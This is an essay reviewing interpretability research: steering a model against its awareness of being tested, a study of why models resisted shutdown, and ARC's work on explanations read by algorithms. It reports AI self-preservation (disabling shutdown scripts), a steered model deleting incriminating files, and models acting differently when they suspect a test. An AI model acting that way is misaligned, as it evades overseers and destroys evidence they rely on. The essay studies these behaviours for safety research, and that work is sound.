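The team's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). One safety test used 100 invented situations to tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had given in about 11% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. But in more than 80% of the situations, Sonnet 4.5 said it seemed to be in a test, so its perfect score could have reflected better conduct, better detection of tests, or both.

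To separate these explanations, Anthropic looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent the suspicion, and steered against them. Ten of the directions came from SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, Anthropic took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

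Steering against any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering against some of them also made it begin to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of situations. Most directions produced misbehaviour in 1–5% of situations, or in none. To control for the effect of disturbing the model, Anthropic also steered with ten random SAE latents. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour.

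In one situation, the model plays an assistant at a company that has improperly shared its techniques with students. A compliance scan is coming, and during a maintenance window the model could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused and gave ethical reasons, with no mention of a test. When Anthropic steered against the idea of being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unstated suspicion of being tested had contributed to the refusal. A reader could not have known this from the original answer.

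Google DeepMind takes the case to show that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough to repair an important safety test. That is broadly right, but the repair was partial. The figure of about 8% is the highest result from fourteen directions, at strengths that Anthropic had tuned to make the effects visible, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave if it believed the situations were real. Steering produced only one or a few bad actions on a 50-prompt test of research sabotage, and none on a test involving financial crimes. Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the directions represented ethical concepts as well as suspicion, or that steering had simply made the model reason less well. The steered model deleted the files without any of the deliberation that usually precedes such an act. The experiment showed that the model's suspicion was part of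 the reason it scored zero, though probably not the whole reason.

The case is also weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. Both the post and Nanda's talk credit the success to a vector from a single pair of prompts, but Anthropic's card does not rank the two kinds of direction. The experiment also did not compare them at equal strength. Anthropic scaled the SAE directions to a common length but left the prompt-pair vectors at their different natural lengths. In a further experiment with longer simulated conversations, the two directions that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour at once were the SAE latent for "fake or suspicious content" and the prompt-pair vector for fictional versus real scenarios. The safer conclusion is that SAEs showed no clear advantage here. A method minimalist would still choose the prompt-pair vectors, because SAEs take more work and so need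 to perform better to justify their use.

SAEs did contribute something that the prompt pairs could not. Anthropic found four of the ten latents, including "fake or suspicious content", by looking for latents that had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training. Such a search can point to test awareness even if nobody has thought to look for it, which fits the DeepMind team's view of what SAEs are for.

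Steering against test awareness has since become a regular part of Anthropic's audits. Anthropic gave it a separate section in another system card and used it again on Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour were still modest.

### Why a model avoided being switched off

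Steering requires access to a model's internals. In a second case that the DeepMind team likes to cite, the researchers never looked at them.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. In its experiment, a model works through a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, before the model has submitted its answers, a message warns that the next request will switch the machine off. Some models disabled the shutdown script, which looked like a drive for self-preservation.

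The DeepMind researchers built a similar experiment for their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they describe in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They began by reading what the model wrote to itself after the warning. When it failed to comply despite having instructions to allow a shutdown, it said that it had to finish its main task, or at least save its progress. This suggested that the model did not know which of its two instructions came first. They tested the idea by changing the instructions, and ran each version 1,000 times:

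| Version of the experiment | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the instructions | 7% |
| Instructions say that a shutdown may come and to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

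Anything other than immediately requesting the next problem counted as a failure, even a harmless look at the files. The 7% success rate in the top row therefore does not mean the model sabotaged its shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The wording that worked for Gemini also worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

The team wanted to know whether behaviour that looks malicious has an innocent explanation, and in this setting they found one with two simple methods. They read the model's reasoning to form a hypothesis, then reworded the prompt to test it. The test was essential because an explanation based on the reasoning alone might be wrong. In Anthropic's later audits, the model's written reasoning left out much of its awareness of graders. Here, the explanation correctly predicted what a change to the prompt would do.

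The finding does not extend to every model or wording. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and the DeepMind researchers got the same result when they tried those instructions. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that resistance depended heavily on the wording and position of the instruction. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers normally use for their most important rules.

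A reader of the DeepMind write-up objected that the worry about shutdown has always been that a capable model will work out that it can't finish a task if someone turns it off. The same reasoning applies to nearly any task, and would also favour gaining power or avoiding oversight. Clear instructions may outweigh this reasoning today without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A member of the team replied that the results can be explained by a model trying to complete one particular assignment, without assuming a general tendency to preserve itself. Both readings fit the data. The experiment shows which instruction the model follows when instructions conflict, but measuring how strongly it was pulled the other way would require another method.

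### Actionability as a standard

The DeepMind procedure is advice for choosing projects, whereas *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for judging finished work. It calls interpretability research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that a person would not have made without the insight.

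Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action. It is low if they only remark that a finding "could inform safety research" and high if they give exact instructions for carrying out a change. Validation is how well they have shown that the action works. It is low for an untested suggestion, however precise, and high for an action whose benefit has been measured in a systematic trial.

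One line of research moved from low to high on both dimensions. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that matches patterns and returns stored information. They recommended no particular use for this finding, so the work was low on both dimensions. From 2022, Meng and others built on it to develop methods for editing individual facts in a model by changing its weights, and showed that the edits worked. Orgad and colleagues rate both this later research and Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 high on both dimensions.

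They think the field has lacked incentives to make this move, since researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that they were not actionable enough. They propose comparing interpretability methods with other approaches as well as with one another. For example, steering a model with SAE latents to make it refuse harmful requests should work better than a well-written prompt or a small amount of extra training. It should also carry over to other settings and leave the model's other abilities intact.

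This standard is broader than that of Nanda's team at DeepMind, which cares mainly about AGI, or of writers such as Hendrycks and Hiscott, who treat safety as the only goal that counts. Orgad and colleagues also include better performance and better decisions by users. Human concepts matter for users' decisions. A radiologist deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know whether it depends on clinically relevant signs, and a list of influential pixels is no use. An explanation has to be comprehensible to serve that purpose, but that is not enough. Earlier studies found that explanations do not reliably improve people's decisions, so researchers have to test whether they do.

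The phrase "would not have made otherwise" is the hard part of the definition. Applying it strictly requires a comparison with people who lacked the insight. Amodei's account of the hidden-goal audit left out that comparison.

### Gaming the proxy

When people work hard to improve a measure, it tends to stop measuring what they care about. This is known as Goodhart's law. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the DeepMind post, describes this as the main risk of the approach. The post gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every lie from a model that plans its deception without stating it.

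The Sonnet 4.5 experiment could have gone wrong in the same way. If Anthropic had searched for whichever vector produced the most misbehaviour, it might have found one that causes misbehaviour but has nothing to do with tests. Jack Lindsey, who led that work, told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during research. The researchers could legitimately optimise how well they suppressed test awareness, but they had to measure the rate of misbehaviour without optimising for it.

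Google DeepMind replies that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own proxies, try them on different data, and replace any that no longer track the goal. This helps with flaws that show up in today's models but cannot reveal how future models will differ. As one commenter on the post observed, prefill attacks work partly because current models are not prepared for them, and a more capable model might detect them. The commenter proposed training models to recognise such attacks and testing methods on those models. Nanda prefers problems that arise naturally in real models, because artificial ones may have their own quirks. Both approaches rely on guesses about future models that proxy-task scores cannot confirm.

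### Breakthroughs and short deadlines

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected, in a comment on Google DeepMind's post, that reasoning about impact in this way steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and Ngo asks what they would have achieved if they had considered only plans that would have an impact within ten years. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes the point with the glassmakers of Venice, whose work around 1600 was practical: they ground lenses for spectacles. Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope that could pick out ships fifty miles away, and the Senate doubled his salary for it. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no obvious practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

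Like Potts's examples, the Galileo example is a selected success, and Galileo's curiosity was far from aimless. After a reader pointed this out, Bau revised the essay to explain that the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun had shaped what Galileo looked for. That makes the example fairly close to what the DeepMind team recommends, which is to explore freely where something important is likely to turn up, except that the team also sets a deadline. Lindsey's team spent a month or two without a clear goal, exploring what a model's "Assistant" character is, before it found a direction that seemed to represent the character and then a practical use for it. A strict two-week limit might have ended that project. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and a search for proxy tasks might never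 have led to it. Google DeepMind accepts these as successes for curiosity, but attributes them partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure of this in advance. For Ngo, knowing in advance is part of the point of a scientific approach. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI's interpretability team gives a practical reason to want that knowledge. People who fix a program by changing settings until it works do not know when it will break again, whereas people who understand the fix have a better idea of which changes will undo it. The Sonnet 4.5 vector is the less understood kind of fix, since Anthropic says it does not know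 how test awareness improves the model's behaviour.

Gao gives a good reason to want deep understanding, but he does not show that the field can achieve it. By his own account, every existing technique scores exactly zero on researchers' strongest measures of understanding, so they use weaker ones. The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. If they are a few years away, a brittle fix that works may be worth more than a theory that comes too late, but if they are decades away, the theory is more likely to be worth more. The DeepMind team argues only that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on a practical problem, and does not want ambitious work to stop.

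### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

Another objection is that practical tests can change what a field counts as progress. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh argues that interpretability researchers take on the extra effort of working with a model's internals and then have to compete with people who just write a better prompt. On this account, work survives if it performs better, whether or not it has taught anyone how the model works, and eventually only improved metrics count as progress. Yogesh would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

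The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people can try to predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it. Orgad and colleagues add that success in an application is evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the method. These replies answer the charge that practical tests and understanding are opposed, but they are less convincing about incentives. The 2021 account of layers as memory would have failed any comparison with a good prompt, and its practical value became clear only when others built on it. Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative, but a reviewer who applies their checklist to a single paper cannot tell whether its insights will later prove useful.

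Bau questions the underlying assumption that understanding is only a means to an end. He thinks interpretability's most important purpose is to help people keep understanding the world when machines do much of the thinking. He wants more work like that of Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Orgad and colleagues count the same study as a practical success. Its outcome can be measured by whether the grandmasters learn something, and a concept that no person can grasp would fail that test however well it described the program.

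## The case for explanations that an algorithm reads instead of a person

Bau values the chess concepts from AlphaZero because grandmasters can learn them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, would accept an explanation as large as the network and just as opaque to people, provided that an algorithm can use it to estimate how the network behaves.

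People would still decide what to estimate. For example, they might define a catastrophe and ask how often a model would cause one. The answer would be a probability, which people can act on, and only the explanation used to calculate it would be unreadable. The result would therefore be in human terms, as Amodei's argument for nameable features requires.

### A lower bar than human understanding

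Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the argument in late 2022 in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. Interpretability researchers often want explanations that are small or that a person can understand. Christiano thought this was probably a "significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what a camera will show and often predicts a smiling face. The model may represent a person standing in front of the camera and compute how light reflects off them, or it may represent somebody tampering with the camera so that it shows a picture of a face. An overseer needs an explanation specific enough to distinguish these two cases. If one neuron stood for "there is a person here", the main task would be to find that neuron, and people could read the result. Christiano did not expect the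 representation to be so simple. If it is a complicated function of many activations, an algorithm can still compute that function, even if nobody can put it into words.

Explanations that people don't need to read are also easier to search for automatically. Once researchers have formally defined what counts as an explanation and have a program that checks candidates, a computer can search for explanations much as training searches for weights. For example, researchers might want to explain why "happy" and "smile" tend to appear together in the output of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. A computer could build an explanation made of 175 billion numbers during training, adjusting it a little each time the weights change, even though the result would be useless to a human reader.

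Christiano's simplest hope was that an explanation never needs to be larger than the model, but he found a counterexample in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. The rules fit into about 200 bits, yet explaining a regularity in the simulation might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. He argued that such a pattern has a large effect only if it often arises by chance, so a search that takes no more computation than running the simulation should find it. This argument supports the claim that explanations take little computation to find, but not the claim that they are small. Christiano considered the first claim a plausible conjecture but had no strong argument that it always holds.

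ARC's standard may be stricter than the usual one in one respect. An algorithm can only use an explanation that is formally valid, whereas a human reader can fill in the gaps in an informal one.

### The trouble with proofs

The strictest explanation a computer can check is a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, with funding from ARC, trained 151 small networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then used 102 different strategies to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

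They first worked out how the networks do the task. Each has a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it reads. It gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies whatever it has weighted most heavily. The proofs use this knowledge to varying degrees:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
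|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check fewer cases still, assuming the worst about the smaller numbers | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The saving in the second row comes from the averaging. If a network gets certain simpler lists right, it must also get right any list that mixes them. The third row also uses the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size.

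The guarantee weakens from row to row, although the networks are the same. Each shortcut ignores part of the computation, and the proof must use worst-case values for that part. Among proofs of equal length, those based on a more faithful simplification gave better guarantees. The guarantee is therefore a useful measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what a component means.

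But the worst-case assumptions accumulate. The attention weights come from multiplying several grids of numbers together. When Gross and colleagues simplified the product, the error was small. When they simplified each grid separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. The errors do not actually combine this way, but the researchers had no short argument to show it. They suspect that many cases have no short explanation that a person could understand.

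The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside these results, concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof must deal with every way the parts of a network could interact, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. It is also notoriously hard to prove that something has *no* structure. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, because they know of no reason for any digit to be favoured, but in 2024 a proof still seemed out of reach. More powerful theorem provers would help only where a reasonably short proof exists.

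### Heuristic explanations

ARC's alternative is to assume that there is no structure until someone points some out, and to make the best guess on that basis. It calls an argument of this kind a heuristic explanation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the central assumption as a formula. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, then

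average of (X × Y) = (average of X) × (average of Y)

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Around 10,000, roughly one number in nine is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about 1% of numbers there. But any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Smaller corrections lower the estimate, and for large numbers the final estimate is about 30% higher than the one that assumes independence.

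The same reasoning gives the same initial estimate for x and x + 1, but that estimate is completely wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic explanation can give high confidence in a false conclusion until somebody notices a missing consideration, so it is always open to revision.

Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. When they find that a neuron for curves feeds a later neuron for curves, they assume that no third neuron cancels the effect unless they have seen one. Christiano and colleagues want a program that applies such reasoning consistently. Their program, a heuristic estimator, would produce a number from the start and revise it as arguments came in, whereas a proof checker reaches no conclusion until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a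 sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change the result. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six.

Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and nothing more is known about them. The best guess for their total is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true total is −1 and the guess has moved away from it. Someone who chose which arguments to submit could therefore mislead the estimator using only valid ones.

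ARC has tried the approach on the networks that find the largest of four numbers. Its explanation roughly follows the proof in the table's second row, but approximates the leftover errors instead of using their worst case, as the proof does. The estimates came much closer to the networks' real accuracy than the proved bounds did. Unlike a proved lower bound, though, an estimate can be higher than the real accuracy.

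### Surprise accounting

Once explanations no longer have to be readable or certain, researchers need another way to tell good ones from bad. The Alignment Research Center proposes surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so correctly predicting one fair coin toss carries one bit. An explanation's score is the sum of two terms, and a lower total is better. The first term counts how many things had to be true of the network for the explanation to fit it. The second measures how surprising the network's behaviour would still be if the explanation were complete.

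ARC's worked example is a small logic circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's upper and lower halves receive the same eight inputs. Each half combines them in pairs through seven gates, in layers of four, two and one, and a final gate combines the two halves' outputs. Some wires have NOT gates on them. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations.

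Without an explanation, we would assign each of the 256 outputs a probability of 0.5 of being TRUE. The total surprise when all of them are TRUE is 256 × log₂(1/0.5) = 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR gate. Stating this takes one bit because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, and the total falls to 107.25 bits.

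The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every wire in the upper half has a partner in the lower half, which makes 15 pairs, counting the two wires into the final gate. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits, which brings the explanation to 16 bits. Partner wires therefore start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves at each layer and is −0.125 by the final gate. This raises the chance of a TRUE output from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17.

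But wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this for seven pairs of gates takes seven bits. By a standard rule of logic, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the lower half always outputs the opposite of the upper half. One of them must therefore output TRUE, which fully explains why the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

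| What the explanation covers | Cost of stating it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC knows that, barring a fluke, there is no further pattern to find, because it built the circuit by choosing the upper half at random and making the lower half its negation. The third row shows a risk in automating the search. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and saves barely more than 15, so a search that accepted only large immediate gains could abandon it just before the step that completes the explanation.

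A person can follow the 23-bit explanation, but this does not affect its score. If a network has memorised a set of facts, a long table of those facts is a good explanation unless another has lower total surprise. Unlike the automated interpretability score, surprise accounting shows how much of the network's behaviour is still unexplained.

ARC could run its circuit on all 256 possible inputs, but nobody can do that with a language model. An explanation can still cover more inputs than the ones used to find it. Someone who had tried only 200 of the circuit's inputs could have found the same patterns, which determine the outputs for the other 56.

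The totals depend on what one considers possible beforehand. The OR gate adds only one bit because AND and OR are the two options and seem equally likely. The options for a language model are much less clear. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes surprise accounting as "an informal framework with many missing details".

### Estimating very rare events

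In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* gave the programme the more concrete aim of estimating a network's average output more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. ARC wants to use these estimates in one kind of safety training. Developers would build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs likely to cause them, and train the model to produce them less often. This requires knowing how often catastrophic outputs occur. If they occur on one input in a trillion, a billion random tests will almost certainly miss them.

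Suppose that researchers study the detector and discover that it reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Suppose they also learn, from the structure of the model and its inputs, that the conditions are independent, and that each holds for one input in a million. Then

probability of catastrophe = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring this probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in all. At a million samples per second, the direct measurement would take more than 30,000 years, while the separate measurements would take three seconds.

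Testing the three conditions separately works only if they are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, and the 3 million samples used in the separate tests would not reveal the error. The conditions might well coincide in a model that behaves badly only in special circumstances, so the model's structure has to be understood well enough to rule this out. ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated than three independent conditions, so it doubts that people could fully understand it and wants an algorithm to read the explanation instead.

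### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as random sampling. In its first version, the principle concerns three things: a network with weights θ, an explanation π of that network, and an estimator G, which takes both and produces an estimate of the network's average output. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every choice of weights an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that for any tolerance ε:

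1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² × the variance of the network's output.
3. G is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error come from sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. If the output is 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25 and the typical error is 0.005. The estimator has to match that accuracy in about the same time.

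"Mechanistic" means, loosely, that the estimator derives its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a simple argument about a network suggests an average output of 0, but 100 trial runs on different inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. If the inputs are 100 bits long, a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100 ÷ 2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, because the trials change its estimate only for the 100 inputs tested. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of why exists, and the estimator may answer 1 only when given that explanation. Refusing to generalise from the trials makes sense for a model that might be deceiving its testers, because such a model could behave well on exactly the inputs they try, though it seems unreasonable for an ordinary network.

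The first version of the principle has a loophole. If the true average is 0.37, the explanation can be the number 0.37, and the estimator can output it. This is short, fast and perfectly accurate, but it contains nothing about the network's structure.

To close the loophole, ARC splits the network's input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*. The explanation is fixed first. Then *c* is random, and the estimator has to give the average output over all *x* for that particular *c*. The condition on error becomes

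average over *c* of (estimate for *c* − true average for *c*)² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of (variance for *c*)

An explanation that listed the answers would need one for every context. With 50-bit contexts, the list would have about 10¹⁵ entries, over 6,000 times the number of weights in GPT-3, and would exceed the length limit. An explanation that describes how the network works can be much shorter and still apply to any context. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context might encode an arbitrary program, and an explanation written beforehand could contain no information about that program.

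### Why structure should be enough

The argument for the principle is that any departure from the default guess must have a cause, which an explanation can describe. For example, a simple argument might predict that a circuit outputs TRUE half the time when the true rate is 49%. Detecting that difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The difference might arise because several gates share an input. The circuit "(A and B) and (B and C)" outputs TRUE with probability 1/8, but treating its two halves as independent gives 1/16, because B is counted twice. If the explanation includes the shared input, the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit.

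Alternatively, only ten of the circuit's inputs may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the number 502, but an explanation that identifies the ten inputs lets the estimator check all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the computation that sampling needs.

If the estimator has time for only 512 of those cases, its advantage is slight, which is why the principle is only that an estimator can do at least as well as sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that an estimator that meets this standard on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that beats sampling on wide networks with random weights, but the method does not yet work on trained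 networks.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also states a "train and explain" version. For every training procedure, there should be a second procedure that monitors the training and builds the explanation along the way. The second procedure should take about as long as the training itself, so running both would roughly double the compute required.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a theoretical reason for watching a model train, whereas most work on SAEs studies only the finished model. ARC researcher Michael Winer explains it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June 2026. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. Studying a model's weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled this way, but an observer who had recorded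 each piece of structure as it formed during training would still have the explanation.

ARC does not require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. Its "train and explain" version guarantees that the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. If no person reads the explanation and the estimator does not check it, confidence in any one estimate would depend on the procedure that produced the explanation.

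### What remains informal

ARC can state its conditions on time and error exactly, but it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole model or in any of its components. By this standard, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is only partly mechanistic, because it multiplies three rates on the basis of known structure but measures each rate by sampling. Avoiding randomness is not enough to make an estimator mechanistic, and a mechanistic estimator may still choose at random which cases to examine closely, as long as it does not treat them as representative.

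The missing definition matters because ARC would like AI systems to search for estimators, and those systems work best with a precise target. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to supply such a target. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does better than sampling, by a small but measurable margin. If that were true, researchers might have been able to drop the word "mechanistic" and search for any estimator that achieved the margin. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Hilton and colleagues verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

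Even without the counterexample, the margin would have been an imperfect substitute, because some non-mechanistic methods that spread their samples evenly, instead of drawing them at random, often achieve it too. Hilton and colleagues say that the counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle and only slightly lowers their confidence in it. It is a larger setback for the hope of stating the principle in simple, fully formal terms.

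The form an explanation should take is also unsettled. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny uninterpreted networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes two ways of grading an estimate: surprise accounting, and comparing the squared error with the computing time used. Neither specifies how to write down the structure of a trained network. Winer's best guess is some kind of compression, such as a short program that reconstructs the weights, since any pattern in the weights can be used to describe them more briefly. But ARC does not yet have a non-trivial example that it fully understands, and Winer writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

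## The case that human concepts may not fit the network

ARC accepts explanations that nobody can read because it doubts that trained networks always have readable ones. Other researchers share this doubt, for reasons beyond the faults of today's SAEs. A network may be too complicated for any short description, or it may use concepts that people do not have. Researchers may also be naming patterns in the data that the network never uses.

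### Systems without a short description

A few screens of code are enough to define and train a network that recognises objects or plays Go. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand this code far better than the millions of weights that training produces.

Lillicrap and Kording use two games to show that a few rules can capture some tasks but not others. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to reduce Go to rules too, but any short list leaves out a great many smaller rules that still matter, and a network that plays Go well has to store them somehow. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any system that copes with the wider world, because much of what there is to know doesn't follow from any general principle. For example, balloons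 are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. A person or a network has to learn each of these facts separately.

Lillicrap and Kording would therefore study the network's design, its objective and the rule that adjusts its weights, all of which people chose. They are writing mainly for neuroscientists, and urge them to ask how the brain learns instead of how it works. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview gives their advice some support, since a search of the training data explained some bad behaviour that the latents had not. But two models built and trained the same way can behave differently, and an auditor has to judge a particular one. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that people, or a future AI, may one day understand a trained network.

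Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, apply similar reasoning to safety. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of the size. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation has to omit something, and it tends to omit the rare cases that fit no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

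They propose working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. In their preferred method, representation engineering, researchers find a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with a broad property such as honesty, and use it to steer the network. They give up on tracing mechanisms but still rely on human concepts such as honesty.

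The argument from size is strongest against a complete explanation. A network's knowledge of balloons might be a long list of parts that are each easy to name, much as an encyclopedia is too long to condense into a paragraph but has entries anyone can read. An auditor who wants to know why a model hid a file needs only the relevant parts. But it is hard to know which parts are relevant and whether any are missing, so the point about rare cases is serious.

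Training also sometimes makes a network simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to get new ones right. Measures of the network's complexity typically fall at that point, which suggests that a more compact method has replaced the memorised answers. But the best-known cases are small networks learning tasks such as modular arithmetic, which has a short rule. Lillicrap and Kording would expect short descriptions in such cases, and grokking does not show that a short description exists for everything a language model knows.

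### Patterns that people cannot see

Even a network with a manageable number of parts might use some that people have no words for. The classic evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers had known for years that changing a photograph of a dog too slightly for anyone to notice could make a classifier label it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that the classifier was responding to real patterns that people cannot see, rather than malfunctioning as many had thought.

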